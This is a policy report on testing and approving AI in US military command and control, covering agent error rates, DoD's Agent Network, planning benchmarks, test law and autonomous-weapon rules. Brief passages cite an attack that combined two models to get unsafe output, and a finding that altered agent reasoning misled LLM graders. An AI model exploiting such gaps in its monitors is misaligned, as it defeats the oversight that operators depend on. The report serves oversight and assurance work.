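The first assumption fails, for example, when an agent proposes both transferring a maintenance unit between support areas and moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before that attack begins. A tester who groups both under "reassign a unit" and samples only the maintenance transfer would approve the whole class, and the attacking force could lose its protection when it is most vulnerable.

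### Errors along a chain

The effect of accumulating variation is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to prepare a plan and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of a flawless run is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

About four runs in ten therefore contain at least one error. To complete 95 per cent of runs without an error, the agent would need to be about 99.9 per cent accurate at each step.

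The proportion of flawless runs depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If all the errors fall in the same 1 per cent of runs, perhaps because the agent misreads the order at the start, 99 per cent of runs are flawless. If no run has more than one error, only 50 per cent are. A tester who knows only that each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time can't tell where the agent falls in this range, so has to test complete runs.

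Checking can help considerably. Suppose a separate program catches 90 per cent of the errors and the agent gets one more attempt at each step that it caught, again with a 99 per cent chance of success. The chance of an error surviving at any one step is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00109

Over 50 steps, about 95 per cent of runs now finish without an uncorrected error. If the checker catches only half the errors, that falls to 78 per cent. A checker built on the same language model as the agent may miss the same errors the agent does, and so catch fewer than half.

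Retrying also takes time. If the checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct steps, the agent repeats two or three steps per run unnecessarily. The agent can recalculate a fuel estimate, but it can't take back an order that a ship has already carried out, so the most valuable checks are those just before irreversible steps.

Some errors matter more than others. A misspelt place name in a heading may do no harm, while a wrong assumption about where the enemy is can spoil every later step.

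### A shared picture and a campaign plan

Richard and colleagues apply their analysis to five invented scenarios. In the first, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of ships. It combines reports from ship radars, aircraft, submarine sensors and allies, estimates where the picture is incomplete and queries whichever source it predicts will fill the gap.

Suppose testers run trials with and without jamming to measure how it affects the picture, and find that accuracy is ten points lower with jamming. But in the jammed trials the agent also switched from its own radars to allied reports, so the testers don't know how much of the drop came from worse radar data and how much from the agent's choice of sources.

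The next problem arises at the change of watch, when the agent passes its picture, including its own inferences, to the incoming officer. Suppose it saw a fishing boat at 02:00 and concluded an hour later that the boat had gone home. The officer who takes over at 04:00 sees empty water, with no sign that this is a guess. The guess also affects what the agent does next. The agent now has memories it didn't have when testers approved it, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has changed the software. Wiping or freezing its memory would make the old tests relevant again, but would also remove the continuity between watches that the crews wanted.

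One remedy is for the system to record the source and time of each memory when the agent stores it. Testers can then change one memory, keep everything else the same and see whether the agent behaves differently. Richard and colleagues report that systems in service rarely keep such records.

In the second scenario, an agent helps plan a campaign. Commanders give it an objective, and it assigns parts of the work to three subagents, which handle supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. The main agent combines their answers into options, stores earlier drafts and revises the options as the weather or the enemy's position changes.

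The plan can fail even if each subagent does its own job well. The supply agent might assume that the ships refuel in the east on day three, while the strike agent assumes they are in the west that day. Tests of the individual agents would not reveal the contradiction. In an ordinary headquarters, the logistics officer and the strike planner would probably notice it when they spoke, but the main agent has replaced that conversation.

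Two staffs that give this system the same information may also get different plans, and wait different lengths of time for them. Testers have to run the system many times from the same starting memory to measure this variation. Human staffs also produce different plans from the same order, so variation alone is a poor reason to reject an agent. But commanders know something about their own staffs' habits and can question the people who wrote the plan.

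Testing the whole assembly is hard. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. They also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them. The experiment didn't involve a command system, but it is a good reason to attack the assembled system in tests and to reopen its assurance case when somebody adds an agent.

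### Ten narrower claims

The documented methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent plans campaigns reliably". Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case might support as methods mature.

Testers would show three things about what the agent is for and what it may do: that it is fit for a role with set limits, that reviewers can recognise an unsafe step even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that software checks high-consequence actions before the agent takes them. The software check is the closest to existing engineering because it resembles a runtime monitor. A rule that the planning agent can't send an order to a missile launcher is easy to enforce at the connection between the two, but it is much harder to write a rule that keeps the agent within the commander's intent.

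Another three concern change. Testers would show that they can distinguish a real shift in behaviour from ordinary variation, determine what caused the shift and whether it was justified, and correct a false memory everywhere it has spread before it affects the mission. The second is particularly difficult because an agent that moves ships in response to new intelligence may issue the same instructions as one that has misunderstood its orders.

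The remaining four apply to groups of agents. Testers would show how far the group's behaviour departs from what tests of its members predicted. They would also show that they can observe messages between agents, trace a failure and its spread, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group. For example, they could plant a false fuel figure in the supply agent's report and follow it into the finished plan.

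Some teams use another language model to grade the agent's steps, which is far cheaper than having officers read thousands of records. Richard and colleagues consider such graders suitable for exploring and sorting results, but not for certification. In one study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

The analysis covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solutions. It rests on inference rather than experiment, and many of its remedies come from preprints and are untried in command and control. Richard and colleagues also do not assess how well operators can supervise agents. Their ten claims are therefore best used as a list of questions for a programme to answer, and DoD already has a programme they could be applied to.

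### What DoD has disclosed about Agent Network

The Department of War launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises that the network's agents will give commanders options "within seconds". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on work by Palantir and by Lumbra, which supplies software for coordinating AI tools.

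The first uses of DoD's agent network are military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. DoD wants units to draw agents from this common network instead of building separate tools. The website of CDAO, the lead office, gives the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but the announcement states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

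DoD promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding, alongside "aggressive timelines". The announcement contains no test plan, operating envelope, maximum error rate or criteria for retesting, such as after a change of language model. In the terms of an assurance case, DoD has published a claim and promised evidence, but outsiders can't examine the argument linking them, much of which may be classified. CDAO staff helped write the 2025 framework, so the office is familiar with what a full case would contain.

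A common network could make that case easier to maintain, because one team could track versions and permissions for everyone. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites an intelligence security official from outside the programme, who said many offices elsewhere in DoD are starting to deploy agents. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own, but acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and thought governing them all would be nearly impossible. This is one person's view, but it suggests that every agent needs to be registered, because an unregistered agent can't be given an expiry date.

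Defense One also reports a theoretical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, or piece of text, so it must fail at tasks that need more computation than its tokens allow. This limit applies to a model working alone, but an agent can pass a difficult calculation to a conventional program, such as a route planner. The argument is therefore a better reason to test which tasks an agent hands over than to rule out agents.

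### Experiments with military planning

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. It gave each model ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and asked for a brief of at most 3,000 words. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs. In one scenario, a good brief had to notice the tension between protecting Cuban civilians now and planning for regime change. National leaders had not yet approved the second task, and the brief had to keep the two apart.

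The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, satisfied 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the main set of models, briefs included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that needed several documents and 33 per cent of those the model had to infer. The models were good at listing the limits on an operation (72 per cent) and poor at identifying what the commander still needed to know before deciding (31 per cent).

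About 60 per cent of the missed points were omissions, which are hard for a reader to notice because no sentence in the brief is wrong. Models also averaged three to five listed mistakes per brief, such as treating an uncertain attribution as fact. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1, but ranked only fifth for coverage. A headquarters would have to decide whether missed points or mistakes matter more to it.

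These results concern the first step of a plan, where an omission can affect everything that follows. Each model received all the documents in one prompt and had no tools, so the results don't measure agents. There is no human score for comparison, so nobody knows how many requirements a good staff would meet in 3,000 words. Another language model did the grading. Adding it to a panel of four planners barely changed agreement, from 0.42 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the planners themselves agreed only moderately. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mostly work for Scale AI, which also sells to this market. *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, by Scale AI staff members Tadross and Jonker (2026), describes agents the company is developing to run thousands of simulations overnight and test plans for DoD.

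In one scenario, a content filter cut off every brief by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and in another it cut off four out of five, all in mid-sentence and without a refusal message. A vendor update could tighten such a filter without changing the model's planning ability, and a headquarters would discover the change during a crisis unless its regression tests included similar material.

An experiment from Zhengzhou University in China did use several agents. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one agent explore routes, another assess the situation and a third write the plan. A separate component checked the plan against hard limits such as ammunition and weapon range. They ran the plans in a combat simulator against an opponent that predicted the movements of important units and responded to them. The system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent and reduced operational cost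 by 41.7 per cent compared with a language model that wrote the plan in a single step.

This supports the idea that dividing up and checking the work can improve plans, although the comparison changes several things at once. The simulated opponent is also useful for testing. Its average suppression rate, a measure of how effectively it countered the plans, was 31.8 per cent higher than that of a rule-based opponent, and it exposed weaknesses that a scripted enemy would have missed. However, Huang and colleagues built both the planner and the opponent, and all the results come from simulation.

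Their evaluation covers mission success, cost and how far units strayed from their planned paths. *WARBENCH* (2026), another test of language models in military decisions, criticises the field's reliance on measures of tactical success, because a system tuned to maximise enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the errors of past wars of attrition. It calls for also testing whether models stay within legal and ethical limits.

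A program office could rerun tests like these whenever a vendor updates its model. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have published their documents and marking criteria, and later models may train on them. A later model's higher score could then reflect either better planning or prior exposure to the test material, and testers would need new scenarios to tell which.

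## Acquisition, test and security approvals in the United States

An assurance case can persuade people that a system is acceptable, but it doesn't give anyone permission to use it. In the US armed forces, that permission comes from several officials, who work for different organisations and look at different evidence. Suppose the port, its 1994 command post and its uncrewed aircraft are American, and a programme manager (the official responsible for buying and maintaining a system) wants to add the classifier.

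Acts of Congress require some of the approvals, and Department of Defense (DoD) policy requires the others. The defence secretary can rewrite or waive policy, but can waive a statutory requirement only where Congress allows it. For example, the secretary can waive a live-fire test of a complete, combat-loaded system if it would be impractical and unreasonably expensive, according to DoD Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The secretary must then notify Congress and explain how testers will evaluate the system instead.

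| Step | Who decides | Main evidence | Statute or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition pathway | The milestone decision authority, who approves a programme's major steps | Urgency, cost, maturity of the technology | Mostly policy; Congress created the middle-tier pathway |
| Test strategy | Programme manager and testers agree on it; the operational test office approves it for programmes on its oversight list | Planned tests, data and resources | Policy |
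| Developmental test | Programme manager, with oversight from the under secretary for research and engineering | Contractor and government tests of the design | Statute for the oversight, policy for most of the detail |
| Authority to operate | Authorising official | Security controls, known flaws, plans to fix them | Statute requires information security; policy sets the approval process |
| Operational test | A test agency in the service runs it; the operational test office approves the plan for programmes on its list | Trained users in realistic combat conditions | Statute for major programmes, policy for most others |
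| Fielding | Milestone decision authority | All of the above, plus need, cost and schedule | Statute for full production of major programmes, otherwise policy |

### The classifier's route to the command post

The acquisition pathway affects how much operational testing comes before fielding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes four weapons pathways: major capability, middle tier, software and urgent. On the software pathway, the classifier would need an initial operational test before it entered service. The middle tier, for rapid prototyping and fielding, calls for an operational demonstration. If the classifier were going straight into service, testers would have to run that demonstration as though it were an initial operational test. On the urgent pathway, a lighter assessment limited to the place where the unit will use the system can be enough.

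The programme manager next sets up a team of testers, users, security staff and other specialists to write the test strategy. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), or Manual 5000.100, requires the strategy to link each decision to the measurements and data it depends on. For example, the decision to let the classifier mark tracks "suspect" might depend on the number of false labels per 1,000 harmless aircraft, with data from 230 live encounters. The team has to update the strategy at each later decision and after any major change to the programme. The manual also lists user trust among the things to measure, along with workload and the crew's awareness of the situation.

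Developmental testers then carry out the trials, simulations and searches for faults described earlier. A failure at this stage is useful because it reveals a problem while the design is still cheap to change.

The authorising official decides whether the security risk is acceptable by examining who can log in, what the software connects to, which flaws remain and how quickly the programme will fix them. These checks do not cover accuracy, so the official could properly grant an authority to operate to a classifier that mistakes birds for attack drones, provided an intruder could not tamper with it.

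Adding the classifier to an older network may also require a separate interoperability certificate from the Joint Interoperability Test Command. The programme needs one if the command post exchanges data with another service, for example with a Navy frigate. The Department of Defense requires certification before a unit fields a new or upgraded capability. During certification, testers can check whether "assumed friend" on the frigate becomes "friend" or "unknown" at the port.

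The operational test uses trained crews rather than the developers' staff. Contractors may take part only in the roles they would have in real operations. If a vendor's engineer adjusts the threshold during the test, the result applies to the port only if that engineer will also be there in wartime. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve the test plan for programmes on its oversight list before the test begins. It later reports to the secretary, Congress and the decision authority.

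For a major programme, the law requires the operational test and the report on it to come before full-rate production, but the decision authority can approve production even if the report describes serious faults. The law ensures that someone outside the programme has tested the system and that Congress can see the result.

The port's classifier costs far too little to count as a major programme, so most of the statutory protection doesn't apply to it unless DOT&E puts it on the oversight list. One criterion for doing so is that a system is "a militarily significant change to an existing system", which describes the classifier well. But somebody at DOT&E has to notice the change and have time to oversee it.

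### What the rules require for AI

The main rules for operational tests of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It requires a programme to keep four sets of data apart. Developers use the training set to teach the model and the validation set to adjust it. They share the test set with the testers so that both measure performance in the same way. The testers also hold an independent test set, which "will not be shared with the developers".

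An independent test set, withheld from developers, gives a fairer estimate of the classifier's accuracy because nobody has used it to choose between versions. Suppose developers build 20 versions, each correct 95 per cent of the time, and try them all on the same 400 images. If the versions make their errors independently, the best will score about 97 per cent by luck. The developers will choose that version, and its score will be about two points too high.

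The independent set must also represent real operations and include new kinds of example and faulty inputs. For the port, this might mean a helicopter before dawn, a camera with salt on the lens and a report with the wrong time stamp. A "trusted agent" appointed by the programme manager helps testers assemble and protect the data. This arrangement works only while the set stays secret, because testers who tell developers which images the classifier got wrong turn part of the set into training data.

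The Department of Defense requires testers to evaluate the model together with its equipment, the other software and its users. Testers must find out whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they can "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". They must also consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit a smaller computer. Live-fire testing, which for most weapons involves explosives, must include attacks such as poisoning the training data or altering an image to fool the classifier.

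Several duties continue after fielding. The programme manager has to set criteria for new tests, and testers have to support drift detection and rollback to an earlier version. These duties resemble the expiry dates and regression tests in a good assurance case. The manual leaves each programme to set its own minimum accuracy and maximum rate of false labels. This is reasonable when the same rules cover a camera and a missile battery, but a programme can follow every procedure and still choose a weak standard.

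The largest gap concerns newer kinds of AI. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, where people label the training examples, and "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". DoD planned to update it once test methods for those types had matured. The port's classifier is covered, while a language-model agent that plans a campaign is not, and nor is a combat pilot program trained by trial and error in a simulator. Such systems still come under the general instruction if DoD acquires them as programmes, so they aren't exempt from operational testing. But testers have no equivalent procedures for them. (Oddly, the manual does mention hallucinations, the invented content that generative models are known for, among the things a test plan should consider.)

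Instruction 5000.98 directs testers of AI to Manual 5000.97, but the AI manual is 5000.101. This minor flaw could confuse a new tester.

Instruction 5000.98 was apparently still in force in the first half of 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, DoD's training university for acquisition staff, lists it alongside entries as recent as April 2026. An instruction issued under DoD's new name, the Department of War, also directs testers to follow 5000.98 and two of its companion manuals. The evidence that the AI manual is still in force is weaker, because neither document mentions it by name. Future revisions seem likely because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DoD in a November 2025 memo to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

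### A new programme, an upgrade or an update

These rules fit a system that moves through distinct stages from start to finish. It is less clear how they apply to AI added to a command post that entered service in 1994. The port's programme manager could treat the classifier as a new programme, with its own pathway and test strategy. The manager could also treat it as an upgrade to the command post, which would call for follow-on testing, the kind that covers modifications, new missions and new threats. Or the manager could treat it as a software update, in which case engineers would rerun the old test cases and security staff would check whether the existing authority to operate still holds.

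Any of these might be defensible, but they produce very different amounts of evidence. The amount of new code is a poor guide to choosing among them. Lowering the threshold for "suspect" from 0.70 to 0.60 changes one number but might double the alarms on a busy night. Allowing the classifier to set "hostile" without asking the identification officer could take a single changed permission, yet it moves the software from recommending to acting. A complete redesign of the map display might involve 50,000 lines of code and have less effect on who is fired on.

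A better criterion is whether the change invalidates a claim the approvers relied on. If they accepted a 1 per cent rate of false labels partly because of the officer's check, then removing that check requires a new operational test, however small the update.

Another difficulty is that the aircraft, the command post and the missile battery may each have their own programme manager, budget and authority to operate. The aircraft's manager can show that the classifier meets its specification, and the command post's manager can show that the old software still works, but neither has necessarily shown that the officer sees the right label on the right track. DoD requires programme managers to coordinate with the managers of connected systems and make those systems available for tests, but at the port it would also help to make one of them responsible for the whole chain from camera to launcher.

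Instruction 5000.98 calls for more frequent follow-on tests of AI-enabled systems, because they change more often. Programmes on the urgent and middle-tier pathways are an exception, although the AI manual still requires their managers to set criteria for retesting. This exception is awkward for AI because these pathways are the fastest, and so are likely to attract software that changes often.

### Cuts to the operational test office

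In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to remove functions that were redundant or not required by statute. The office was to keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). DoD expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that the existing arrangements slowed the delivery of weapons. Accounts of the cut differ because a defence official counted the 82 civilians and 12 military personnel in post beforehand, while GAO counted 126 authorised civilian positions.

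GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a briefing for Congress on the reorganisation, followed a year later. It found that the staff cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. It also reports that the office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

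DOT&E's list shrank by about a third. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E judged that others no longer needed its attention, so the shorter list is not by itself evidence of neglect. But the office shrank by considerably more than the list. Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programmes, often outside their own field, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. For the port, that could mean nobody at DOT&E is well placed to ask how jamming affects the aircraft's reports.

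Middle-tier programmes are the clearest example of programmes that might escape scrutiny. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110, or 14 per cent. DOT&E staff warned GAO that the services could use rapid pathways to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires. GAO did not report that any service had done so.

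Cutting DOT&E's non-statutory functions may remove the work that matters most for AI. The statutory duties centre on major programmes, such as bombers and submarines. A learned classifier or planning tool can cost little, be added to an older system and still influence every shot a battery fires. DOT&E has discretion to oversee such a tool, but discretionary work is the easiest to drop when staff are short.

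The public can also see less of what DOT&E finds. By August 2026 DOT&E had put its annual reports, including old ones that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a DoD identity card. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The law requires DoD to publish the reports online. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to object to the restriction.

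The official's concern is plausible, because a program that reads 20 years of reports could well find patterns that a human analyst would miss. But DoD already produced classified versions for sensitive findings, and allies, researchers and taxpayers could learn from the public ones at least whether a system had met its test requirements. DoD could state in a public summary that testers found a classifier unsuitable at night without giving the angle from which it fails.

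### Faster security approvals

Systems traditionally get an authority to operate through DoD's version of the Risk Management Framework. Security staff choose a set of controls, document them, have assessors check them and then ask the authorising official for an approval, which often lasts up to three years. Critics object that the paperwork takes months and describes the system only as it was on the day of the assessment. A classifier retrained every month would change 36 times during a three-year approval.

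In September 2025 DoD announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It has five phases (design, build, test, onboarding and operations) and relies more on automated checks and continuous monitoring. It also encourages reciprocity, in which one official accepts evidence that another has already reviewed. Five months later the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) set out how to look for security faults during development.

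Continuous monitoring suits learned software much better than a three-year certificate, as long as it covers the model's results. Ordinary security tools can detect an unfamiliar login or a changed file, but not a classifier that has started to label fishing boats' flares as drones while its files remain intact. The port would need separate monitoring of the model's results and somebody with the authority to act on it.

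Reciprocity saves the most time when many units buy the same equipment. DoD has specifically called for reuse of approvals for counter-drone systems. If one base has already had a counter-drone radar's code scanned and its passwords checked, another base gains little by repeating the work. But the second base may connect the radar to a different network, on which more people have accounts. Its official can reuse the evidence about the radar but still has to examine the connection. Similarly, the port could learn something about the radar's electronics from performance results at a desert base, but very little about how the radar handles waves.

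DoD's January 2026 AI strategy sets the most ambitious timetable, aiming to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that don't come from statute, including most of the steps the port's classifier would go through. The board can't waive operational testing of a major programme, but a language model added to an existing headquarters system probably isn't a major programme.

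The 30-day target is hard to meet under the ordinary test rules. For a programme on the oversight list, DOT&E must receive the final test plan at least 30 days before the test starts. If a vendor released a model on 1 March and the programme submitted its plan the same day, the test could not begin until 31 March, when the model was supposed to be in use. The Department of Defense allows the parties to agree on a shorter timetable, but it would be better for DOT&E to approve one standing plan in advance. Each new model would then be tested with the same scenarios, withheld data and pass marks, and only an unusual result would need a new decision.

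Even with a standing plan, a programme is limited in what it can test within 30 days. Automated tests can run thousands of prompts through a new model overnight, but finding out whether trained staff notice its mistakes takes much longer, because they have to come together, learn how the model behaves and work through realistic problems. The programme could use the month to approve the model for low-risk work, such as summarising unclassified reports, and extend its role as results from operators arrive.

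Testers may also have trouble getting evidence from vendors. Under the AI manual, testers should use the contract to seek access to training data, model parameters and training methods. A small company that builds one classifier for the port might agree, but a laboratory that sells the same language model to millions of customers has much less reason to hand over its parameters for one military contract. DoD would then have to rely more on testing the model's outputs, which shows what the model did in the test but is less help in explaining why.

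### A new command, and what Congress has required

In September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, reports directly to him. In a memo of 30 November, the team set deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress on the command's authority to buy equipment and 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee for commander. The team wrote that if Congress passes no legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

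None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing. The command is supposed to work with industry to build uncrewed systems rapidly, so it may end up both buying them and representing the people who use them. Special Operations Command already has its own power to buy equipment, and one advantage of combining the roles is that operators who sit near the buyers can reject a clumsy design early. But a commander under orders to field thousands of drones would also be judging whether they had been tested enough. The secretary could delegate powers to that commander, but this wouldn't remove the tests required by law for major programmes. For cheaper drones, the separation between the command and its testers would depend largely on policy.

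Congress has so far not set a test standard for military AI. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires DoD to form a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027. Many models could enter service before the framework exists, because a strategy issued about 17 months before that deadline called for new models within 30 days.

The House passed its defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 in July 2026. The bill would create a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across DoD, including those found in testing, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The port might learn from such a record that another base's classifier had failed in low sun before its own failed the same way. The committee's version also proposed a framework to speed up the security authorisation and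 deployment of AI models, and trials of near-real-time security monitoring in command-and-control systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*.

According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, the committee's bill would authorise a command for autonomous systems and direct DoD to establish an "ecosystem" for AI agents. It would also standardise the Risk Management Framework across the services, which suggests that senators don't think the framework's 2025 replacement settled the matter. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds concern in both chambers that DoD has not used the flexible powers it already has. If lawmakers are right, existing law is not the main cause of delay.

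None of this was law by mid-November 2026, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain. The two chambers still had to agree on a text, and a dispute over the defence budget was delaying the negotiations.

### How much delay testing causes

The case for faster approval starts from slow delivery. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability. In 2019 the average for 82 programmes was ten years, so delivery has become slower since DoD revised its policies to emphasise speed. Both timelines are too slow against an enemy who changes drones every few months. Hegseth summarised his answer in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

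The 12-year average is weak evidence against testing, however, because it covers the design and manufacture of ships, aircraft and other large systems and doesn't separate out the time spent waiting for tests or approvals. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing. GAO replies that a test is often the "canary in the coal mine", revealing unrealistic assumptions that the programme began with. If the port's classifier fails a test at night and the engineers need six months to fix it, the fault causes the delay, and without the test the port might have discovered the fault only after an attack.

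GAO attributes some of the delay to the test system. DoD's policies for the major and middle-tier pathways largely do not provide for involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models or collecting users' opinions throughout. When testers first see a design near the end, they find expensive faults with little time left to fix them. GAO made 13 recommendations, and DoD fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. These changes would save time by moving tests earlier rather than omitting them.

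The evidence that fast approval puts faulty systems into combat is also weaker than critics of fast approval sometimes imply. GAO warned in 2026 that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but Military Times notes that GAO had not confirmed a case. The Navy's stalled drone boats failed in an exercise, and the Army's authorising official found the security faults in Next Generation Command and Control in an early prototype. A supporter of rapid development could fairly cite both as successes, since people found the faults before the systems were used in combat.

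Problems were found in one case because sailors wrote a frank report, and in the other because an official was free to describe a favoured programme as very high risk. Neither case supports removing the people who do this work. The lack of a confirmed failure is also less reassuring since the cuts, because a smaller office will look at fewer systems and the public can no longer read its annual reports.

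Hegseth's approach of accepting acquisition risk to reduce operational risk works when the main danger is late delivery. Buying 1,000 drones before the design is perfect may waste money, but it may also give a unit something to fight with. However, if nobody finds a fault in a classifier during acquisition, the fault remains after the port accepts the system and becomes an operational risk, which the crew discovers with live missiles.

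How long the port should wait therefore depends on what the crew would do without the classifier and what the classifier is allowed to do by itself. A crew under nightly attack, with radars that can't distinguish drones from gulls, has good reason to accept a partly tested tool, but in peacetime, with civil aircraft overhead every few minutes, it has little to gain from hurrying. In either case, the port could first approve the classifier only for pointing a second camera, and not let it change the identity field until the longer series of trials is complete. The crew would then have a useful tool within weeks, and testers could use recordings from those weeks to prepare for the next approval.

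## Weapon reviews and the rules of allied states

The approvals described so far cover whether a system works and is secure. Other rules govern how much of a firing decision a machine may make and whether a weapon is lawful. In the United States, the main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, sets requirements for all of them and requires senior officials to approve some, but it doesn't ban any class of weapon.

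### Who selects the target

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if the operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The port's missile battery could fall into any of these categories without new hardware. It is semi-autonomous if an officer selects each track, and operator-supervised if it fires by default but the officer can cancel the shot. It is autonomous and unsupervised if nobody can cancel the shot.

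A "specific target group" means something like a particular flight of aircraft, not a model of aircraft. The officer may therefore select the six drones approaching from the north, but not all drones of that make. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a scout spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. The six drones at the port might likewise split up and mix with others the officer never saw.

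The definitions also use different tests. A weapon is classed as autonomous by what it can do and as semi-autonomous by what its owners intend it to do, so one weapon can fit both definitions. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and is exempt from senior review, if it has no mode in which its owners intend it to select its own targets, and the only difference between an exempt weapon and one that is not may be a software setting.

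### Human judgment and senior review

All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Just Security describes the vagueness as deliberate. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level varies with the circumstances. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by switching the battery to automatic fire only during a raid, after closing the civil air corridor.

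Some of the other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for input. Its displays must make clear which actions the system will perform and which it leaves to the operator. Testing must be realistic whichever acquisition pathway the programme uses, and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the risk of unintended attacks to be "acceptable", and specifies that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

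Autonomous weapons need senior review unless an exemption applies or an earlier approval already covers them.

| Use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An officer selects each drone and the battery fires at it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The battery selects drones during a mass attack on the port, and an officer can stop it | Operator-supervised | No, because it is local defence against equipment |
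| The same battery, with nobody able to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |
| An armed drone boat searches the coast for enemy launchers, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | Yes, because it is not local defence |
| A jammer selects drones and blocks their radio links | Autonomous | No, because the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |

The exemption for local defence is understandable because a crew may not have time to approve every shot in a mass attack. It covers only weapons used against "materiel", meaning equipment, and whether a weapon qualifies depends on its intended target. If the port's classifier mistakes a rescue helicopter for a drone, a battery exempted from senior review as an anti-drone weapon will fire at people.

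When review is necessary, it happens before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the system before development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

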